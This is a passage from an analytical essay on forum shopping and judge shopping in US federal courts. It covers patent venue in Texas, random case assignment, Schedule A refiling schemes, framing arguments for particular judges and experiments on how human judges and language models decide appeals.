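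Connolly's order discouraged plaintiffs who wanted to keep their backers secret from suing in Delaware, but it did not change the law or prevent anyone from filing, and they could avoid it by suing elsewhere. Over those 21 weeks, filings rose by 8 per cent in East Texas, by a third in northern Illinois, and from 9 to 40 in Massachusetts. Because the Delaware and Waco changes came three months apart and both affected non-practising entities, the totals don't show which court a new East Texas suit would otherwise have gone to. In fiscal 2025, Delaware received 385 fewer suits than its 2022 share would have given it, which is a large shortfall compared with the 551 in West Texas.

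Changes at the Patent Office are a less likely cause of the original surge, because filings in East Texas had nearly doubled by September 2024 and the Board became stricter about granting reviews only in early 2025. Phillips, O'Brien and Chagnon (2026), in *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led To More Patent Litigation*, report that the Board agreed to review about 70 per cent of challenged patents in 2024 and just under 30 per cent under the office's current director, John Squires. Fewer reviews make patents safer in every court. In the model, the owner who would lose 3 could sue again in another court once the risk of invalidity there fell from 25 per cent to below about 22 per cent. The change may therefore have helped to revive some suits in 2025.

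National growth in patent suits does not explain the rise in East Texas up to fiscal 2024 either. A growing total would lift filings in most courts, but between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024 the national total fell while filings in East Texas more than doubled. The total did grow in calendar 2025, when plaintiffs filed 4,547 patent suits, 19.6 per cent more than in 2024 and the most in ten years, according to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina 2026 Patent Litigation Report* (2026). Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026) reports that East Texas received 1,245 of them and West Texas 531.

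Filings had been climbing, but they dropped to about 1,900 in the first half of 2026, even though the Board had grown stricter. Phillips and colleagues, lawyers at a patent firm, suggest that high costs, disclosure rules and doubt about how long the Board's new practices will last have held plaintiffs back. Filings picked up in the third quarter, with 1,216 suits, according to *What Patent Litigators Should Know From Q3* (Kass, 2026).

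East Texas juries also have a reputation for favouring patent owners. They already had it in 2021, when plaintiffs filed twice as many suits in West Texas as in East Texas, so that reputation alone can't explain why plaintiffs returned to East Texas.

### How much of the advantage survived

One judge again hears a large share of the country's patent cases. Albright received about 20 per cent of them at his peak in 2022. Phillips and colleagues put Gilstrap's share at 23 per cent in 2025, and Kass puts it at nearly a quarter of the suits filed in the third quarter of 2026. By this measure, the lottery in Waco changed which judge plaintiffs chose but did not reduce the concentration of cases before one judge.

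But concentration doesn't measure what plaintiffs gain. Gilstrap was already hearing most East Texas patent cases in 2022, when many patent owners who could have filed with him chose Albright. They presumably expected to do better in Waco, so they lost something by having to file in Marshall, unless Gilstrap's court has since become more attractive. A company with an office in Austin and none in East Texas can also avoid being sued in Marshall if it is incorporated in another state. Nobody can add up these losses without knowing the settlement amounts.

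The Texas record therefore supports the claim that some shopping moves when a favoured court closes. It gives less support to the stronger claim that plaintiffs get back everything they lost. If Helmers and Love are right, hundreds of the suits filed in Waco while Albright was available would not have been worth filing in any other court at the time. It is unclear how many of those plaintiffs would now find it worthwhile to sue in Marshall.

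Some shopping also continued inside West Texas. A week after the July 2022 order, Judge David Counts of the Midland-Odessa division, another former patent litigator, adopted a standing order based largely on Albright's. The Western District of Texas' *Amended Order Assigning Business of the Court* (2022) gave Counts every case filed in that division, where the Waco lottery did not apply. Ganglmair and colleagues saw no shift to the district's other divisions by October 2023, but by April 2026 Counts was receiving more patent suits than Albright. In May 2026, Scherer reported in *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* (2026) that a new assignment order had made Midland-Odessa an option for plaintiffs who wanted to know their judge in advance.

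A plaintiff who files there may not be able to keep the case there. In May 2026 Gilliland moved a suit from Midland-Odessa to Austin because the defendants' physical evidence was in Austin or Chicago. Fish & Richardson's *Texas Round Up May 2026* (2026) includes this among several transfer rulings.

Albright had moved to the Austin courthouse in 2024 to be closer to home. He told Bloomberg Law in April 2026 that he missed being a trial lawyer (Autullo, 2026, *Judge Albright, Texas Patent Magnet, Leaving Bench in August*), and in September he joined a law firm's patent litigation team in Austin. By the time he left the bench, he was receiving only about 130 new patent suits a year. The district's chief judge cancelled the trial dates in his remaining cases while the court found new judges for them (Davis, 2026, *Trial Dates Vacated In Former Albright Cases, Schedules Stay*), so patent owners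 who had gone to Albright for an early trial no longer had a date.

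## Does random assignment stop litigants from choosing a judge?

Random assignment removes a plaintiff's gain from judge shopping only if the judges in the pool lean in different directions and she has to keep the one she draws. Neither condition holds reliably in American federal courts. People who challenge national policies can file in a district where most of the judges are likely to favour them, and plaintiffs who draw a judge they dislike can sometimes withdraw and file again.

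### One judge and a national policy

Republican officials in Texas often chose their judge when they challenged the Biden administration's national policies. The New Republic's *Republicans Keep Turning to the Same Texas Judges to Block Biden’s Policies* counted 20 suits by the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, early in Biden's term. He filed 13 of them in single-judge divisions, where Donald Trump had appointed every judge. According to the Migration Policy Institute, Texas filed at least seven immigration suits in one rural division, where it was almost certain to get a judge who had repeatedly ruled against the administration.

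Litigants can be nearly certain which judge they will get even if a second judge takes a few of a division's cases. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had earlier tried to overturn the Affordable Care Act, heard more than 85 per cent of civil cases in the Wichita Falls division of the Northern District of Texas at the time. In five of the district's seven divisions, all or most cases went to one judge.

A division's only judge can discourage forum shopping without any change in the rules. Jeff Brown, the only judge in Galveston, began ordering plaintiffs whose cases had no obvious link to the town to explain within 14 days why they had filed there. Defendants then had a week to respond before he decided whether to transfer the case. Legal Dive contrasted this with Amarillo, where Matthew Kacsmaryk continued to receive conservative cases from elsewhere. Orders like Brown's work only where the judge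 doesn't want the cases, and plaintiffs can still file in a division where the judge is willing to hear them.

### Guidance that courts could decline

U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) describes a policy that the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, announced on 12 March 2024. It says judges should be assigned at random from across the whole district in civil suits that seek to bar or require state or federal action, whether by injunction or by declaratory judgment (a formal ruling on the parties' legal rights). The committee behind the policy reasoned that a nearby courthouse matters less when a ruling could affect a whole state or the country. Courts could still assign all other cases to a division's only judge.

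Three days later the committee's chair, Judge Gregory Van Tatenhove, sent the courts a memo stating that district courts "should apply district-wide assignment" (*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, Van Tatenhove, 2024). The memo left out criminal and bankruptcy cases and set out ways judges might follow the policy, according to the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. Each court kept its statutory power to divide its own work. By 20 March the law professor Josh Blackman, a critic of the policy, considered it "all-but-dead" (*Progressive Lawyers Engage In Actual Judge Shopping In Alabama*, Blackman, 2024).

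Senator Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, objected that the reformers had gone through the wrong branch of government. McConnell (2024), in *Single Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, added that the Senate confirms judges in small and large courthouses alike, and that random assignment would not fix the root problem. He is right about confirmation, but a qualified judge can still lean toward one side, and random assignment would stop plaintiffs from choosing a judge for that reason. His objection about the branch of government is stronger, since a legislature could have made the change binding.

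The Northern District of Texas declined to adopt the policy. It was still assigning cases by division in September 2026, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). O'Connor is now the district's chief judge.

In February 2025, by contrast, the federal court in Massachusetts adopted random assignment for suits seeking to bar or require enforcement of a federal law nationwide, CBS News reported. Opponents of Trump's order on birthright citizenship had sued in the state weeks earlier. The court has two divisions with one judge each, Springfield and Worcester, and Democratic presidents appointed both judges. Trump's opponents might otherwise have filed in those divisions to choose their judge. But adoption is voluntary, so a court that is content to attract forum shoppers can keep its old rules, and a plaintiff needs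 only one such court where they can establish venue.

### What a district-wide lottery would change

If the Northern District had adopted the policy, a Republican challenger to a Democratic policy would still have drawn a Republican appointee 89 per cent of the time, because Republican presidents had appointed 16 of its 18 judges when The New Republic wrote about it. Trump's opponents also have favourable courts. RealClearInvestigations' *Tipping the Scales* (2025) examined 350 suits against his second administration and found 80 per cent of them in 11 district courts. In several of those courts, a challenger could be almost certain of drawing a Democratic appointee. Plaintiffs filed 143 of the suits, or 41 per cent, in the District of Columbia, where Democratic presidents had appointed 73 per cent of the active judges, compared with about 60 per cent nationally.

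A hypothetical example shows how much each kind of choice helps a challenger. She wins 80 per cent of the time before a judge appointed by a president of her own party, and 30 per cent before any other judge.

| Challenger and court | Chance of a judge from her side | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, drawn from all judges nationwide | 40% | 50% |
| Conservative, drawn from the Northern District of Texas | 89% | 74% |
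| Conservative, single-judge division | 100% | 80% |
| Liberal, drawn from all judges nationwide | 60% | 60% |
| Liberal, drawn from the District of Columbia | 73% | 67% |
| Liberal, single-judge division | 100% | 80% |

The conservative challenger gains 30 points by choosing her judge. Random assignment within the Northern District would reduce that gain by fewer than six points, because most of her advantage comes from the district. The liberal challenger gains about seven points by filing in Washington, and would gain another 13 if she could choose a sympathetic judge. If she files in a district where a Democratic appointee is almost certain, she gains nearly all of those 20 points even though the court assigns judges at random.

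These figures treat all judges appointed by presidents of the same party as alike, which understates the effect of random assignment. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, studied votes in cases against the second Trump administration's immigration policies. Trump's nominees to the lower courts were twice as likely to vote for the government as other Republican presidents' nominees, whose votes were statistically indistinguishable from those of Democratic presidents' nominees. A random draw among Republican appointees is therefore still a gamble, and the table omits the advantage a plaintiff gains by choosing a particular judge.

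Klerman also found that the difference came almost entirely from judges aged 55 or younger, who may be influenced by the hope of promotion. If that pattern holds, a lawyer can partly predict a judge's lean from the judge's age and appointing president. Even a newcomer without an archive of past rulings could then shop for a judge fairly well in cases of this type.

### Reducing what a friendly judge can give

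In *Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court limited what a judge can order instead of changing how judges are assigned. District courts can no longer issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. An injunction must now go no further than protecting the plaintiffs in the case.

Limiting relief to the plaintiff reduces the gain from shopping, because a favorable judge is worth more when more depends on the ruling. Suppose that a federal rule costs each of 1,000 firms $10,000, and that one of them can raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points by choosing its judge. The choice is worth $3 million to the industry if victory frees every firm, but only $3,000 if it frees the plaintiff alone, which might not cover the cost of hiring a lawyer in a distant town.

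The reduction is smaller when the plaintiff represents many people. An association with 300 of those firms as members still has $900,000 at stake in its choice of judge if the order can cover all its members. Plaintiffs can also bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA Ensures That the Debate Over* (2026) points out that the Court also left open, in a footnote, whether the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people challenge most federal regulations, lets a judge set a regulation aside for everyone.

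Robertson (2026), in *Preserving Preliminary Relief*, accepts that the ruling addressed real concerns about forum shopping and single judges controlling national policy. But she argues that it may have gone too far, because an unconstitutional policy can continue to harm people who never shopped for a court while they organise a class action or coordinate separate suits. Congress could restore broader injunctions, since the Court based its decision on the Judiciary Act, not the Constitution.

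Vladeck had earlier proposed a narrower penalty. In his *US v. Texas amicus brief*, he argued that the Supreme Court should consider Texas's judge shopping when deciding whether to grant an equitable remedy such as an injunction. That would reduce the reward only for plaintiffs who had shopped for a judge, but a court would have to decide which plaintiffs had done so.

### Who shops for courts and who shops for judges

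Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman measured forum shopping and judge shopping in suits over the immigration policies of the Biden and Trump administrations. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for courts, but only conservative plaintiffs shop for judges. The Klermans also report in the abstract that, based on "the limited evidence now available", neither the 2024 policy nor *CASA* seems to have curbed either practice.

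The caution is warranted because *CASA* was little more than a year old when the abstract appeared, and a change of president in January 2025 also changed which side was suing. If conservative groups file fewer suits in Amarillo while a Republican is president, they may have less to sue about. The effect of the 2024 policy is even harder to judge because courts could decline to adopt it. Its failure to stop judge shopping in a district that never adopted it is evidence against voluntary guidance, but doesn't show how well random assignment works where courts use it.

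The Brennan Center, a liberal policy institute, compares forum shopping to striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to placing jurors on the panel. Liberal plaintiffs may judge shop less because they disapprove of it or because they have fewer chances. The Center partly favours the second explanation, since most single-judge divisions have conservative judges. But Santa Clara University's *Leavey Professor Christian Helmers Teams with Santa Clara Law Professor Brian Love* reports that Helmers and Love identified almost a dozen single-judge divisions with a relatively liberal judge, and had not seen Trump's opponents shop there in the same way. Lack of opportunity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some liberal lawyers may think a ruling from a judge they obviously picked would carry less weight on appeal, or they may do well enough in Washington and Boston without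 picking a judge.

The finding also covers only immigration policy. Blackman accuses progressive lawyers of judge shopping in Alabama, where very few district judges are Democratic appointees, and notes that none of it happened in a single-judge division. His account is hostile, but it is a reminder that litigants with a strong enough reason to avoid most of a court's judges will look for ways around random assignment.

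The federal government now files in these courts too. In a KERA interview about the Justice Department's growing use of the Northern District of Texas, Mattathias Schwartz, a *New York Times* reporter who had examined O'Connor's court, said the administration complains about "rogue" judges when it loses but takes its own cases to individual judges in North Texas. The Federal Trade Commission has also sued a transgender health organisation in a Texas district known as friendly to conservatives (Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*).

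The 2024 policy would do little about a suit like that one, because it applies to plaintiffs who want to block or compel government action, and here the government is suing a private organisation. A court that followed the policy could still assign such a case to the only judge in a division.

### A nationwide lottery

Klerman and Klerman recommend drawing judges at random from the whole country in cases of national importance. In the table above, this would return each challenger to the first row for her side. It would remove the gain from choosing a judge and also the gain from choosing a district, which a lottery within a district cannot remove.

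For nearly forty years, when parties have appealed the same agency decision to different appeals courts, a panel of judges has sent the appeals to one court at random. *An Overlooked Footnote* proposes extending that panel's authority to district court suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The existing lottery includes only the courts where someone has appealed. If a new lottery worked the same way, a coalition could fill it with friendly districts by filing in each of them. Drawing from every district would prevent this.

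Even under a nationwide random draw, challengers could improve their odds by filing parallel suits. Suppose three associations challenge the same rule separately, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and one victory is enough to set the rule aside for everybody. If the results were independent, at least one challenge would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in a single-judge division. The true figure would be lower, because the suits raise the same legal question and judges read one another's opinions. The advantage disappears only if the judge drawn for the first challenge also hears every later challenge to the rule.

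Somebody would also have to decide which cases are nationally important, and plaintiffs would have a reason to describe theirs as local. A draw from all districts could send a Texas rancher's challenge to Maine, where a judge would have to decide whether the dispute was really national before anyone reached the merits. Appeals courts in different regions have different precedents, so the draw would also determine which precedent applied wherever they disagree. Plaintiffs would no longer control that choice, but chance could determine whether a national policy was upheld until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

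These problems seem manageable for a small class of cases, such as suits to set aside a federal regulation, where the parties argue over documents and few witnesses need to travel. Congress would probably have to act, because statutes govern venue. In July 2026 a Republican senator introduced a bill that he said would fix judge shopping, but court observers doubted it would make much difference (Bublé, 2026).

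### Drawing again in Illinois

The Northern District of Illinois assigns cases to judges at random, but some plaintiffs there have found a way to get another random assignment. They bring "Schedule A" cases, named after an attached list of online sellers. A brand owner accuses dozens or hundreds of sellers of infringing its trademark, copyright or patent in a single suit, which costs far less than suing each one separately. It also asks the judge to freeze the sellers' assets immediately.

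Whether a case can stay large depends on joinder, the rules on which defendants a plaintiff may combine in a single case. Some judges in the district allow hundreds of apparently unrelated sellers, while others make mass suits almost impossible. Fackrell, in *Amending Schedule A*, reports that a growing number of judges have also required higher bonds, money the plaintiff puts up in case the freeze proves unjustified. The judges' leanings therefore vary widely and are well known.

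The law professor Sarah Fackrell calls the plaintiffs' response "defendant pinching". Fackrell, in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A*, sets out the steps:

1. The plaintiff files a suit against a list of sellers, and the court assigns a judge at random.
2. If the judge is one who questions mass suits, the plaintiff immediately amends the complaint to drop every seller but one.
3. The plaintiff files a new suit against the sellers it dropped, and the court draws a judge for that suit.
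4. If the new judge is also unwelcome, the plaintiff repeats the second and third steps.

The first judge keeps a case with one defendant, while nearly all of the money moves to the new suit. Fackrell compares this to a casino cheat who reduces a bet at roulette after seeing where the ball has landed. Plaintiffs have told judges that they are only complying with each judge's view of joinder. That would explain why they drop sellers after drawing a strict judge, but not why they then put the same sellers together in another mass suit.

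In *Marshall Amplification v. Xingrunshangmao*, the plaintiff conceded three times before the case reached Judge Blakey, twice before Judge Alexakis and once before Judge Chang, that it could not properly join the same defendants in one suit. On 12 January 2026, Blakey called the practice "a willful abuse of the judicial process". He pointed out that a plaintiff who believed in its theory of joinder could have argued for it before either earlier judge and appealed if it lost.

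That remark points to a harm beyond the wasted time of several judges. An appeal could have produced a binding rule on joinder and narrowed the differences among judges that made it worthwhile to try for a new one. By withdrawing each time, the plaintiff kept the question away from the appeals court, much as a repeat player settles a case that might set a bad precedent.

Blakey dismissed the suit with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again, and imposed no further penalty. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, called such consequences "consistently anemic" and urged judges to refer the lawyers to the state bar. Goldman and Fackrell are long-standing critics of Schedule A litigation, so their wording is partisan, but Blakey described the conduct about as harshly.

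### What another draw is worth

We can estimate the value of redrawing with the same kind of model we used for choosing among several judges. Let judges' leans be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The plaintiff files, sees which judge she has drawn and knows that judge's lean. She can keep the judge, or pay c to refile and draw again from a large bench.

She should refile whenever the improvement she can expect from one more draw is greater than c. This gives a threshold z, the lean at which she would be equally happy to keep the judge or try again:

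φ(z) − z·(1 − Φ(z)) = c

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of judges with leans below z. The left side is the average amount by which a new judge's lean would exceed z, counting judges below z as no improvement. At the threshold, refiling is worth z to her after subtracting its cost, c. She doesn't pay c for the first draw, so her expected net gain over the whole process is z + c.

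| Cost of each refiling (c) | Keeps a judge whose lean is above | Average number of refilings | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 37 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | −0.90 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | −1.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If one unit of lean is worth $100,000, as in the burnt-barn example, a refiling cost of 0.1 is $10,000. At that price the plaintiff refiles four or five times on average, spending about $44,000 to get a judge whose lean is worth about $145,000 to her. Her net gain of about $100,000 is roughly what she would get if she could choose freely among four judges whose leans she knew, so when refiling is cheap, random assignment can be nearly as good for her as choosing her judge.

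If refiling costs $100,000, she refiles only when she draws a judge at least $90,000 worse than average, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. Her expected gain falls to $10,000. As the cost rises further, refiling soon becomes rare, but the option always has some value because she might draw a judge hostile enough to justify the cost.

Imperfect knowledge of how the judges lean would reduce these gains, as it does when a plaintiff picks her judge directly. In Schedule A cases she probably knows how they lean, because judges publish their views on joinder and a firm that files many of these suits will have appeared before most of the judges.

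### Whether the sanctions were large enough

A penalty enters the model through c. If a refiling costs a in fees and lawyers' time, and a judge catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F, then

c = a + pF

Raising c from $10,000 to $100,000 requires an expected penalty of $90,000. If judges catch one refiling in four, each penalty has to be $360,000.

Dismissal with prejudice can be a heavy penalty for a plaintiff whose claim is valuable in any court. It does less in a Schedule A case. Suppose that a mass suit is worth $100,000 before half of the judges and nothing before the strict half, and that refiling costs $1,000. A plaintiff who always keeps her first judge expects $50,000, and one who can redraw without limit expects $99,000. Now suppose that every strict judge who receives a refiled suit recognises it and dismisses it with prejudice. After an unlucky first draw, the plaintiff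 can still pay $1,000 for an even chance of $100,000. Her overall expectation is

50,000 + ½ × (50,000 − 1,000) = $74,500

Perfect detection has removed only half of the plaintiff's gain from redrawing, because the suit was already worth nothing to her before a strict judge. To make the first refiling unprofitable, the court would have to add a fine of at least $98,000 to the dismissal, or $196,000 if strict judges recognised only half of the refiled suits. Her real loss from a dismissal is somewhat larger than zero, since she could have sued the sellers one at a time. But if these numbers are roughly right, the sanction in *Marshall Amplification* was too small. It also fell on the client, while the law firm could use the method again for somebody else. Goldman proposes a referral to the bar, which would reach the lawyers, who are the repeat players.

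A court can also undo a refiling without punishing anyone. Newsmax, a conservative television network, sued Fox News for monopolization in a Florida federal court in September 2025 and drew Judge Aileen Cannon. She quickly dismissed the complaint as badly drafted but let Newsmax correct it. Newsmax instead dropped the case and within an hour filed a very similar complaint in Wisconsin. Law & Crime reported that Judge William Conley found this to be forum shopping and transferred the suit to Florida, where it could go back to Cannon.

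Conley regarded the decision as fairly close. Antitrust law let Newsmax choose a court anywhere in the country, and he wrote that the result would have been different in a place with an obvious connection to the case, such as New York. He objected mainly that Wisconsin had no particular link to the dispute and that Newsmax gave no reason for the change, and a better-prepared plaintiff could avoid both objections.

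Transferring a refiled case back to the first judge takes away the benefit of getting a new judge but adds little to the cost of trying. If the first judge leans against the plaintiff by one unit, a new court would assign an average judge, and refiling there costs 0.1 units, then refiling is worthwhile unless the chance of being sent back is above 90 per cent. Transfer alone therefore deters refiling only when plaintiffs are nearly certain it will follow.

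Courts can more easily stop most plaintiffs from refiling in the same district to get a new judge by returning the case to the judge who had it first. Under Rule 41(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can generally drop a suit once, early on, and keep the right to bring it again. Lawfare notes that the federal appeals court covering Texas has recognised that this can enable forum shopping, especially in districts that don't automatically send the new suit back to the original judge. In districts that do, refiling doesn't get the plaintiff a different judge, so the size of any fine hardly matters.

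Sending related cases to the same judge can also help a forum shopper who likes the judge she has. It let patent owners with suits already before Judge Albright keep getting him after the Waco lottery began. To avoid this, a court could return only dropped and refiled claims to the original judge, and assign suits against new defendants at random.

A return rule depends on the court noticing that the claims are the same, and plaintiffs have already made this harder. Fackrell reports that some Schedule A plaintiffs have begun to drop all but one seller from a suit, wait, and then drop the last one. Because many of the filings are under seal, she could not tell whether or how they were refiling the claims. If every new complaint had to list any earlier suit against the same defendants, a clerk could match the two. A plaintiff who left one out would be hiding a fact from the court, which is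 easier to prove than a motive for refiling.

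## Can a claim be framed to suit a particular judge?

A lawyer who can't change judges still controls much of what the judge reads. She picks the legal claims, the facts to stress and the arguments to lead with, and sometimes she picks the client. Random assignment does little to prevent this, because federal rules normally let her amend her complaint once without permission early in the case, when she already knows who the judge is.

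### Fitting the case to the judge

One technique is to choose among the claims that the same events support, as the farmer's lawyer did with the burnt barn. Albert Ferens also had this choice because his contract and warranty claims were still timely in Pennsylvania after his injury claim had expired.

Groups that bring test cases also choose the plaintiff, much as Galanter's repeat players choose which disputes to take to judgment. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, challenged laws that treated men and women differently, and several of her clients were men. One was Stephen Wiesenfeld, a widower with a baby son, who could not get a Social Security benefit that a widow would have received. The all-male U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him without dissent in 1975.

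NC State's *Litigant Shopping for Supreme Court Cases Can Backfire* (2024) describes research on unexpected plaintiffs, such as the Black grandmother whom lawyers found to challenge gun restrictions. The researchers concluded that such a plaintiff can increase or reduce public support for a ruling, depending partly on the legal issue. They studied public opinion, though, and judges may react differently.

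Lawyers also present the facts to fit the test they expect a judge to apply. Some judges readily dismissed software patent suits early, on the ground that the patents covered only conventional computing. In *Aatrix Software v. Green Shades Software* (2018), the appeals court for patent cases held that a patent owner could avoid early dismissal by alleging specific facts to show that the invention was not routine. This gave patent owners good reason to include such facts in their complaints. They can't make them up, because a lawyer who signs a federal complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence to support them or probably will.

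Lawyers can also fit an argument to a judge's method of interpretation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protected gay and transgender employees. Several of the justices were textualists, who go by the ordinary meaning of a statute's words when Congress passed it. The employees' lawyers argued mainly from the law's words rather than its broad aim of equality. If an employer fires a man for dating men but keeps a woman who dates men, they said, it has fired him because of his sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a textualist appointed by Donald Trump, accepted this argument in his opinion for a six-justice majority. The three dissenters also argued from the text but read it the other way, so fitting the argument to the justices' method did not guarantee their votes.

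Quoting a judge's own opinions is a more personal version of the same technique. When the federal government defended the Affordable Care Act in 2012, its brief cited Justice Antonin Scalia's 2005 opinion in a case about home-grown marijuana, where he had taken a broad view of Congress's power over commerce. A judge who rejects an argument built on his own words has to explain what is different this time. Scalia and three other justices explained the difference and voted to strike down the whole Act.

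### Does framing win cases?

These examples show that lawyers adapt to judges, but a few famous cases can't show how often adapting works. In *Supreme Court Litigants and Strategic Framing*, Wedeking (2010) asked whether parties choose their frames strategically and whether those frames affect their chance of winning. A frame is a party's account of what the case is about. For example, a dispute over a school's search of a pupil's bag can be about the pupil's privacy or everyone else's safety. Wedeking drew on the political scientist William Riker's idea of "heresthetic", the art of setting up a choice so that one's own side wins. Wedeking found evidence that parties frame their cases strategically.

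The effect on outcomes is harder to establish. Schoenherr's dissertation on attorneys before the same court compares arguments that follow the Court's existing approach with "entrepreneurial" ones that try to change an area of law. She found that which kind attorneys choose can change the justices' decisions, and that attorneys look for signs of which kind the justices will accept.

But lawyers don't choose frames at random. A lawyer with strong precedents will naturally follow the existing approach, while one whose precedents are all against her may have to propose a new one. If the first lawyer wins more often, her stronger precedents may fully explain the difference. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *Fighting Words* (McCammon and Beeson-Lynch, 2021) found important shifts in how reproductive-rights lawyers framed their arguments across pivotal Supreme Court cases, but the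 justices and the laws at issue were also changing. An experiment can avoid these problems by giving judges the same case and varying one feature at random.

### Federal judges and an unsympathetic defendant

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, ran such an experiment with 32 US federal judges. Each judge spent 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a real case at an international criminal tribunal, with invented briefs on one easily understood point of law. Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by independently varying a weak precedent and a legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant that made him more or less sympathetic.

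Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

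The sample is small. If 16 judges saw each defendant, the difference comes to about seven judges. If 90 per cent upheld the decision for one defendant and 45 per cent for the other, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 28 points either way, so the real difference could plausibly be from 17 to 73 points. If about 65 per cent of judges upheld the decision overall, the margin for the effect of precedent would be about 33 points either side of zero. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly large effect of precedent, which makes the finding that the law doesn't matter weaker than the finding that sympathy does.

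Later experiments had mixed results. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case. Klerman and Spamann registered their analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The study found no evidence that sympathy affected decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

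Sympathy may matter more in a war crimes appeal than in a dispute over a car accident, or the 2016 estimate may have been too high. Either way, a lawyer can't count on gaining 45 points by making her client likeable.

The judges' silence about the defendant still matters for gaming. A lawyer who studies a judge's opinions learns which reasons the judge gives, but these may not be the ones that decided the case. An appeals court has the same problem because it reviews the written reasons and can't correct an influence the judge didn't mention.

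### The same appeal before a language model

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares how 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools decided the war crimes appeal. The judges' decisions followed sympathy, while the students' followed the law. The judges appear to be nearly the same group as in 2016, so the new evidence is mostly about students.

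In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. Like the students, it followed the precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. Their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that this held even when they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

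University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a similar pattern in a case about which state's law applied. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner thought this might be a weakness because it made the models resemble law students, whom few people would want as judges.

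A model that ignores sympathy can still be swayed by a skilful advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 real cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judges. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half of its trials if the quality of argument made no difference. They measured persuadability for a pair of advocates as

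p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 0.25.

Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. On average across the pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 90 per cent of the time. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments, which has no legal significance, between 11 and 58 per cent of results changed.

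Low persuadability was not always a good sign. The least persuadable model on average, a small version of GPT-5 with almost no reasoning, was also the one that changed its answer 58 per cent of the time. It probably failed to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so neither gained an advantage. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Emotional appeals had less effect in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), which used 20 models to play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Adding a statement from the defendant left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statements made verdicts harsher on average. No human jurors decided the same cases, so it is unclear whether people would react the same way.

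### Persuading a judge and exploiting one

A lawyer who argues from a statute's text before a textualist judge gives reasons that the judge considers relevant and can check. She is persuading the judge on the merits, even if she would have argued from its purpose before another judge. A lawyer who opens a brief about a missed filing deadline with a photograph of her client's children is trying to exploit the judge's sympathy, because the photograph has no bearing on when the papers arrived.

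One way to separate the two is to imagine that the opponent tells the judge why the lawyer chose her approach. A good textual argument would lose little force, since judges know that lawyers study them. The photograph would lose most of its effect on a judge who wanted to follow the law. A quotation from the judge's earlier opinion might or might not keep its force. It is a good reason to decide the new case the same way if the earlier case was similar, but if the lawyer has taken the words out of context, they work only by making it awkward for the judge to disagree.

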